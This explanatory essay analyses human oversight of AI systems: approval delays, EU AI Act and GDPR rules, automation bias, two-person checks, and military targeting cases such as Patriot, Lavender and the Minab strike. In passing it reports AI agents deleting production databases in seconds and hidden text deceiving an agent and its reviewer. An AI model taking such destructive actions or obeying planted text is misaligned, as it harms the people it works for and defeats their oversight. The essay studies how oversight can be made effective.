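Results from a 30-second wait can't fill this gap, because a longer wait works differently. A reviewer can reread a command in 30 seconds, but a day leaves time for a colleague to come back from a meeting, a customer to complain, or a monthly program to run and fail. The reviewer may also forget about the request, and then the wait helps only if someone else is watching.

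Agents often leave people no time to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of agent failures, includes a category of incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop the action. Because an agent works in steps, there could have been an opportunity to intervene, but it had passed before anyone could use it. A delay before execution deliberately creates that opportunity.

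### Delays already in use

Amazon's service for managing encryption keys makes customers wait 7 to 30 days before it destroys a key, with 30 as the default. Destroying a key makes the data and backups that depend on it permanently unreadable. During the wait, nobody can use the key, but the customer can cancel the deletion. A program that still needs the key will usually fail, just as the billing program failed when the reviewer renamed the table of idle accounts. Customers can also set an alarm that goes off when something tries to use the key.

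This is a good design because the wait produces new information, but it can still fail to reveal that the key is needed. An archive that people open once a year may not be needed in those 30 days, and a server that holds a working copy of the key in memory can keep running without an error.

GitHub lets programmers set a wait timer of up to 30 days and require a reviewer's approval before a new version of their software goes live. The timer starts when someone triggers the release, so if the reviewer approves after it has run out, there is no time left to reconsider. A team that wants a delay after approval would need to start the timer at that point. The timer also doesn't give anyone a reason to look at the release during the wait.

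Railway keeps a deleted volume's contents for 48 hours under the hold it extended after the PocketOS deletion, but customers can lose access to them immediately. They therefore tend to discover a wrong deletion quickly, while they can still reverse it. Keeping the volume working until the hold ended would cause less disruption but would also hide the mistake.

Bank holds on suspicious payments are more selective. A British bank normally has to complete a payment by the end of the next working day. Since October 2024, it has been able to take up to 72 hours longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. Often a fraudster has tricked the customer into approving the payment, much as hidden text can deceive an agent and then its reviewer. Asking the customer to confirm again might get the same answer, so the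 bank needs time to look for outside evidence.

The bank holds only payments that look suspicious, and an employee has a specific question to investigate during the hold. An approval gate could work the same way. If the software found that a program had used the old table last week, it could hold the approved deletion and send a question about it to the person who runs that program. Most deletions would go ahead without a wait. But a selective hold can't catch mistakes that look normal, which a hold on every deletion can.

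### How long to wait

A simple model shows how the length of the wait should depend on the situation. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let *p* be the probability that an approved action is wrong, *H* the harm if it runs, *r* the rate per hour at which corrections arrive and *c* the cost of each hour of waiting. The probability that a correction has arrived after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*rt*), so the wait is worth

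net gain = *pH*(1 − e^(−*rt*)) − *ct*.

Each extra hour is worth less than the one before, because a mistake that someone is going to notice has probably come to light already. The best time to stop waiting is when the harm avoided by waiting a little longer, *prH*e^(−*rt*) per hour, has fallen to the hourly cost *c*. This gives

best wait = ln(*prH*/*c*) / *r*,

as long as *prH* is greater than *c*. If it isn't, the best wait is zero.

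Suppose 1% of approved deletions are wrong, a wrong one costs $500,000, and waiting costs $100 an hour. Corrections arrive at a rate of 0.5 per hour, so the average correction takes two hours. The best wait is ln(25)/0.5, or about 6.4 hours. It would stop 96% of the wrong deletions, for a net saving of about $4,160 per request. The net saving would be about $1,870 with a one-hour wait and $2,600 with a 24-hour wait. A wait of more than 50 hours would cost more than it saved.

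| Situation | Corrections per hour (*r*) | Cost per hour (*c*) | Best wait | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.5 | $100 | 6.4 hours | $4,160 |
| The right people get a message | 2 | $100 | 2.3 hours | $4,720 |
| Few people look | 0.05 | $100 | 18.3 hours | $1,170 |
| Nobody looks | 0 | $100 | None | $0 |
| Live cyberattack | 0.5 | $50,000 | None | $0 |

Having more people check the action makes the delay shorter and more valuable. A company that wants a safer delay should therefore tell the people who would notice a mistake, such as the owners of the programs that use the table, before it considers lengthening the delay.

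A hold costs money and has no benefit if nobody reviews the action before it ends. This can easily happen by accident. For example, a 6.4-hour hold that starts at 6 p.m. ends soon after midnight, before anyone is back at work. The company should count only the hours when someone is available to object, or end the hold at a fixed time the next afternoon.

The best wait is also zero when waiting costs too much. In these examples, where corrections arrive every two hours on average, the limit is $2,500 an hour. During a live cyberattack, an agent might propose disconnecting a server while intruders copy customer records from it, and every minute of review lets them take more. The company may be able to start with an action it can undo, by disconnecting the server immediately and waiting before wiping it, since wiping could destroy evidence or data it later needs. Combat can leave even less time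 than a cyberattack, with decisions made in seconds.

The wait can be much longer when each hour costs little. Railway's 48-hour wait would barely be worthwhile at $100 an hour, but storing an unwanted volume for two more days costs very little. If waiting cost $1 an hour and a correction took ten hours on average, the best wait would be about 62 hours.

The best wait also depends on how many harmful actions the reviewer catches. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, a reviewer with a 50% catch rate approved five harmful actions among about 9,795, so *p* was about 0.05%. With the other numbers unchanged, the best wait is about half an hour and is worth only a few dollars. A company could reasonably skip the wait for most actions and reserve long waits for those with a higher chance of error or a much larger *H*.

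In the model, every mistake would eventually be discovered and corrections arrive at a steady rate. If half the mistakes could never be discovered during a wait, the best wait in the main example would fall to about five hours. The model also leaves out any effect of the delay on the reviewer. Someone who knows that an approval won't take effect until tomorrow may check it less carefully and leave the rest to colleagues. Even if this doubled the share of wrong approvals to 2%, only 0.08% of all approvals would be wrong and still run after a 6.4-hour wait, compared with 1% without a wait. But if the colleagues relied on the reviewer and didn't check, twice as many wrong deletions would run as with no delay.

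One way to protect against this is to cancel an irreversible action unless someone confirms it at the end of the wait, after seeing what has happened in the meantime. With GitHub's timer, Railway's hold and Amazon's key deletion, by contrast, the action goes ahead if nobody objects. Requiring confirmation would add a decision to every delayed action, and some harmless ones would lapse because people were busy, but no deletion would run without someone checking it.

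## European law on oversight, logs and checks by two people

Companies that delay a deletion for a day, or ask reviewers for a written reason, mostly do so by choice. EU data protection law already restricts decisions made without real human involvement, and from December 2027 the AI Act will require human oversight of certain AI systems. For one type of system, two people will have to check each result. Evidence from a hospital and a bank suggests that requiring a second check can achieve much less than intended.

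### What the AI Act requires

Most of the relevant duties apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because people use them in areas such as education, hiring, credit scoring, asylum and criminal justice. Others are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covers. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. A coding agent does not become high-risk just because it can delete a database, so these duties would probably not have covered the agents that Lemkin and Crane used.

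The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate.

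Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve an action before the system takes it. A system that acts immediately could comply if someone watches it and can press a stop button, provided that level of oversight suits the risk. A stop button would have been little use to PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver could remove the second check where it matters most, because a wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

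*Recital 73*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports a lenient interpretation of the rule. One of the two people may be the system's operator, the checks should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to record the checks automatically.

*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identities of the people who verified the match. An auditor could see who checked a match, but not necessarily how long each person looked at it or whether either had doubts.

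Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The period has to suit the system's purpose, so six months won't always be enough. For example, a bank that deleted its logs after six months would have none to consult if a wrongful loan refusal by its system came to light a year later.

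Article 26 also requires police to request authorisation when they use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect. The request must go to a judge, or to an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If it is refused, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. The rule doesn't apply to the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Approval after a search can work because the police can delete the results, but deleting them doesn't undo an arrest.

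### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, none of these three articles applies. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the sensitive areas. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those areas and to 2 August 2028 for products, but left their wording unchanged. The legislators said they postponed the articles because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

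If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a provider that sells one unit before that date can keep selling the model unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. But a private company that buys an existing hiring tool in 2027 may never have to meet Article 26 for it, unless its design changes significantly.

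The amendment also softened a training duty already in force. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. Once Article 26 applies, it will set a stricter standard for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

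### What the Act leaves out

Articles 12, 14 and 26 don't require a reviewer to write a reason, record rejected alternatives or wait before signing off. They also don't require anyone to measure a catch rate.

Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to requiring a written reason. It lets some people affected by a decision ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer can write this explanation after the decision, so it needn't affect the reviewer's thinking beforehand. The recital on the two-person check treats delay as a problem to avoid rather than as a safeguard.

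These devices could still become binding indirectly. Article 14 lets a provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use. If the instructions for a benefits system required officials to write a reason before accepting a recommendation to refuse a claim, an office that skipped this step could be breaking the law. A provider has little reason to add a step that customers would find a nuisance, but the Commission could recommend one in the guidelines it must issue on these articles.

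### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains a test of human involvement. It generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as a cancelled contract or a refused social benefit. It allows exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. An agent's deletion of 4,212 customer accounts could come under Article 22 if it ended those customers' contracts, but deleting test data would not.

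Data protection regulators still treat a decision as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the system's results without influencing them, so a company can't avoid the prohibition by having someone approve everything. Regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Many reviewers at approval gates would have trouble meeting this standard, especially if they see only a command and two buttons.

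In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice took a broad view of automated decisions in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. The court looked at whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on the score, even if an employee formally made it, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They conclude that a company could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. They consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision.

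The Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among national governments appeared to drop that change. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the European Parliament must also approve the final law.

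The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more detailed advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper sets a higher standard than the wording of Article 14, though it is not a legal interpretation. It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the decisions, and effective if it has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm. Oversight by a reviewer who reads every request carefully but catches nothing would not be effective.

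Much of the guidance is about assumptions that the EDPS considers wrong, including that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. One example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool. That alone doesn't show automation bias, since the tool may often have been right. Stronger evidence comes from a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. Assigning a competent person, as Article 26 requires, therefore doesn't remove the problem.

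The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends that deployers treat a system as if it were acting on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations. It also recommends giving reviewers enough time and checking their work through audits and samples.

### Legislating against a bias

The AI Act names only one psychological bias, automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe that no earlier EU law explicitly named any. They see several difficulties in basing a legal duty on this bias.

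Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes only the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's reviewers. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the reviewers' workload and training, and whether they have to answer for their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, and that Article 26 can already be read this way.

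Compliance is also hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind. A provider might claim to have created it by adding a warning to the manual, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this isn't enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Awareness itself is probably not enough either, since Skitka's students knew their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its false instructions. But if a warning doesn't satisfy the law, a regulator has to show that the bias affected decisions. A single wrong approval can't establish this, because careful people make mistakes too, and recreating the reviewer's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the working conditions and look for suspiciously fast decisions in the logs.

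Even an expert may not know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring system's provider treats a selection as fair if the share of women invited to interview is at least 80% of the share of men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. A reviewer who accepts the list has ignored a numerical warning. But one more invitation to a woman would have closed the gap, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on that threshold, so nobody could say with confidence whether the reviewer trusted the system too much.

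Laux and Ruschemeier prefer a flexible duty to a fixed list of measures because the causes of automation bias differ between uses, other biases may matter more in some of them, and the research is still developing. They want the technical standards that support the Act to refer to the current "state of research" on how people work with AI, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with new findings. A narrow rule against automation bias could also lead a provider to protect itself by filling the screen with warnings that the AI's output may be wrong. Reviewers would then reject more good decisions, which would harm the deployer and the people affected.

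The mixed record of written reasons in medicine supports this caution, since a law requiring them everywhere would probably produce a lot of meaningless text.

A company can meet a flexible duty on paper without making oversight effective. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that industry may gain too much influence over the standards, and when the research is uncertain, a company can cite whichever study suits it. They suggest that the best safeguard might be to test each oversight arrangement for bias, but doubt that legislators would require this expense for every high-risk system.

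Seeded errors would make such a test cheaper. The law could let companies choose their own methods but require them to measure the catch rate and the false rejection rate on cases with known answers. This would provide the repeated decisions that a single lawsuit lacks. It would suit face matching or deletions much better than hiring, where people disagree about the correct answer.

### Double-checking medicines

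The two-person rule for biometric identification is more specific than the duty of awareness, and it resembles a rule hospitals have used for decades. In a 2021 study in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues examined how nurses at a children's hospital double-checked medicines. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observations with the medical records to find errors.

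Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses completed one for 3,332 of them (94%). But only 36 of the completed checks were independent. Westbrook and colleagues call the other 3,296 "primed", because one nurse shared information with the other that could influence the result, for example by announcing the dose before the second nurse had worked it out.

Where policy required a double-check, doses that received one were not significantly less likely to involve an error (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). A moderate benefit is still possible, because the comparison included only 231 doses without a complete check. The study is evidence against double-checking as nurses usually did it, but only 36 checks were independent, far too few to show whether it helps when two people work separately.

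The results were better when nurses had a choice. They double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy didn't require it, and errors were less likely in those cases (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). A nurse who asks for a second opinion may have a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something to look for. More careful nurses may also have asked more often, and the study can't separate these explanations.

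Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. At an approval gate, that time might be better spent on a few actions where someone has a specific reason for concern.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead, three people approved a payment of nearly $900 million, almost all of it the bank's own money.

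The bank's software could make the intended payment only by treating the whole loan as if Revlon were repaying it. To keep the principal inside the bank, the staff had to redirect it to an internal account by filling in three fields, but they filled in only one. One employee entered the payment, another checked it and a senior manager approved it, and all three believed that one field was enough. The software then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but didn't show how much. The staff would have expected this warning anyway, since the interest was supposed to leave.

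Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million, and a court ruled in their favour in 2021. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022, so the payment was legally reversible, but only after two years of litigation.

A fourth person with the same training would probably have made no difference, because they would have shared the belief about the one field. All three looked at the settings, which seemed right to anyone who misunderstood the software. If the screen had shown that nearly $900 million was about to leave the bank, they could have seen that something was wrong without understanding the fields.

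### What a second reviewer adds

A short formula shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of harmful proposals, and an action runs only if both approve it. Let *k* be the correlation between their misses. It is zero if one reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the other's, and one if they always miss the same proposals. The share that both miss is

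*m*² + *km*(1 − *m*).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap from whatever the reviewers have in common, such as the same screen, training or persuasive explanation from the agent.

If each reviewer misses half the harmful proposals and their misses are independent, 25% of those proposals get past both reviewers and 75% are caught. If the correlation between their misses, *k*, is 0.6, then 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 40%, get past both and 60% are caught. If *k* is 1, both reviewers miss the same proposals, so the second catches none that the first missed.

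A second reviewer also increases the number of harmless proposals rejected. The table adds a second reviewer to the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, with the same catch rate (50%) and false rejection rate (2%) as the first. It assumes the correlation is the same for false rejections.

| | One reviewer | Two, independent | Two, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals stopped, out of 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6 |
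| Harmless proposals blocked, out of 9,990 | about 200 | about 396 | about 278 |

With a correlation of 0.6, the company would pay for nearly twice as much reviewing to stop one more harmful action, and would block about 78 more harmless ones.

Even this gain assumes that reviewers work as carefully in pairs as they do alone. It can disappear if each relaxes because a colleague is also checking. With *k* at 0.6, the pair's catch rate drops to 50%, no better than one careful reviewer's, once each reviewer's own rate falls from 50% to about 40%. If the reviewers are independent, each one's rate can fall to about 29% before the pair loses its advantage.

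Pairing weak reviewers doesn't make a strong check either. Two people who each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, the rate for Anthropic's testers, would together catch about 25% if their misses were independent and 18% if *k* were 0.6.

A company can estimate *k* by giving both reviewers the same seeded errors. If each reviewer misses 50 out of 100, and 40 of the errors are missed by both, *k* is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.25, or 0.6. The company could try to lower the correlation by hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second, or by giving them different evidence. For the idle accounts, one person could review the agent's request while another looked for recent payments in the billing records.

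Giving the two reviewers different evidence may be especially important for face recognition. The system searches a database for the most similar face, so its wrong matches often look very like the person on camera. Two people comparing the same pair of photographs could easily make the same mistake. A second reviewer who checked whether the matched person was in another city that day would be much less likely to repeat the first one's error. Article 14 requires the two people to verify the match "separately", but it doesn't specify whether they need different evidence or whether the second may see the first's answer. The log has to name both people, but their names alone would not show whether the second check was independent of the first.

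## Human approval of machine-selected military targets

The AI Act doesn't cover purely military systems, where a wrong approval can kill people. Some approvals respond to an incoming threat, and a crew that waits may die. Others are for planned strikes on buildings or named people, and commanders usually choose when those begin. A short interval between alert and sign-off is therefore much easier to justify for an incoming threat than for a planned strike.

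### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can shoot them down. A psychologist who worked on Patriot describes its two modes in a report for the think tank CNAS (2017). A person orders each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system can fire unless someone stops it.

In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

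The symbol was less reliable than it looked because Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land also fit them. The missing reply was misleading too, because the aircraft's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second kind of query that all coalition aircraft could answer. The battery's crew also had little information from other units because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

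The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held fire, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also followed the rules for self-defence, and if the target had really been a missile, waiting could have killed them.

In April, a Patriot shot down an American fighter and killed its pilot after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. defense secretary, counted nine engagements of real missiles and 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot therefore fired on about one friendly flight in 20,000, but enemy missiles were so rare that the two mistakes made up almost a fifth of its engagements.

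The British inquiry recommended research into IFF failures and closer coordination over airspace. The commander who reviewed it added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. The Defense Science Board wanted better IFF and information sharing between air defence systems, and more "operator oversight and control" of Patriot's major actions. More control requires more skill from operators, but 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened their ability to keep track of everything else in the sky, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

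Most of these changes take effect before an alarm, so they would improve the decision without using up any of the crew's minute.

### An experiment on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice in a similar task. They surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by certain features, and practised five times with feedback. They then had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden.

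After most answers, participants saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was correct.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. This figure understates the influence of the advice, because participants had no reason to change their answer when the advice agreed with it. If half the recommendations were wrong, about half would have contradicted the participant's first answer, so participants may have changed their answer in up to 46% of disagreements.

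Participants with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge with an index that combined quiz results, familiarity and experience. Participants with the lowest scores changed their answer an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. The estimate for the highest scores is less certain because few people scored that high. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

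Other effects were also modest. The harder tasks raised the rate of switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by about 1.7. The harder tasks gave participants three seconds less and also hid the aircraft better, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the shorter time.

Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice questions right, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice and change their answers. An appendix comes closer to measuring errors by comparing changes that corrected a wrong answer with changes that made a right answer wrong. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This gives some support to training reviewers in how AI works, though people who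 know more about AI may differ in other ways too.

The participants were members of the public, and no lives were at stake. They worked under time pressure similar to a Patriot crew's, so the results are weak evidence of how an officer would decide with days to check a building.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for possible air strikes (Abraham, 2024). According to the report, which drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, the system marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

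According to the report, as reproduced by Longreads (2024), officers did not have to examine thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One officer said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The officer said people often acted as a "rubber stamp".

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) puts the system's reported error rate at 10%. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. Checking that a target is male can reveal a woman marked by mistake, but it can't show whether a man is a militant. The check as described would therefore catch almost none of the men wrongly marked as militants, however carefully the officer carried it out.

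The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, the military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

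The military described what its rules require, and the officers described what they say happened, so both accounts could be partly true. A log of how long each review took, what the officer saw and how many targets officers rejected could settle much of the dispute, but the military doesn't appear to have published one. The 20-second figure comes from one officer and may not be typical.

Days before a strike, officers could have checked whether a person Lavender had selected was a militant, since that doesn't depend on where the person is. They could then have left only the location and the risk to bystanders for the final decision, when the army might have had little time to strike before the person moved.

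### The school in Minab

The US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is probably the best-documented recent use of AI to nominate targets, though important facts are still missing. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and a total of 13,000 within a month. They had help from the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. US officials say Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

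On the first day, American missiles hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school had once shared a compound with a naval base. Satellite images from 2016 already showed a fence between the two and a separate school entrance, according to CNN reporting summarised for the Chinese news agency Xinhua by 袁 (2026) in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*.

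A letter from 25 senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites press reports that in 2019, long before the strike, an analyst had recorded that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database.

Sources told CNN that both of the military's target databases also carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Commanders could bypass these warnings, as doctors could override the hospital alerts, and Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders did so for "expediency". Analysts under pressure to supply targets had first updated those that posed the most immediate danger, such as missile launchers and aircraft. That order was sensible, but it doesn't explain why commanders approved the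 other targets before anyone had updated them.

Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, which found that Maven had helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, which it did not do for Minab. If so, that was automation bias. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

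It is unclear how much AI contributed to the choice of the school in Minab, Iran, as a target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said human error was responsible. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot of this kind apparently was not decisive in selecting targets. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, and David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision.

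Even if a person approved this target, the public still doesn't know who it was, how long they took, or whether the warning was on their screen. The military's inquiry could provide these details, but the Pentagon had not published it as of late October. A US official told CNN that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

### The dispute over speed

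A 2021 book by an Israeli officer, whom +972 identified as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200, argues for faster approval. An extract in AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024) quotes the book as describing a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. If an army takes a day to approve a strike on a mobile missile launcher, the launcher may move or fire first. There is also reason to hit some fixed targets quickly, because a large opening attack can destroy weapons before the enemy disperses them.

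Critics question whether more strikes bring victory. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". There is also no good evidence that AI makes strikes safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis of early AI targeting in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that AI reduced harm.

For planned strikes, much of the checking can happen before the timetable becomes tight. The senators' letter points out that the US government had spent weeks planning the war. If an analyst takes half an hour to compare old and new images of a fixed site, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or ten hours for a team of 50. At the later pace of about 430 targets a day, 27 analysts working eight-hour days could keep up. The half-hour is a guess, and some sites would need much longer, but the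 total is small for a military that can plan for weeks.

Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to gather new evidence. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the Minab site was military unless they compared current images with older ones. An officer who spent an hour rereading the same database entry would probably still have approved the strike. A better rule for fixed targets would block approval until someone has checked a recent image. A Patriot crew facing a missile could not follow this rule and would need an exemption, but a planned strike on a building rarely would.

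### What US policy requires

The main US policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to have controls that trained operators can readily understand. It doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and it sets no minimum time for review.

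The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it exempts certain systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks if a person supervises them. It gives less guidance on planned strikes based on software like Maven, which proposes targets but doesn't fire at them. The law of war still requires commanders to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and they can do much more in weeks of planning than in one minute.

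In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause and independent audit after a strike causes grave civilian harm. Such a pause would come too late for the first victims, but it could stop the same faulty data from causing another mistake.

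Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase that does not mention targeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

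An earlier promise did appear in writing. In November 2024, the White House's summary of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi said that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's promise covers far more decisions, but an officer who approved each target after 20 seconds would arguably satisfy it.
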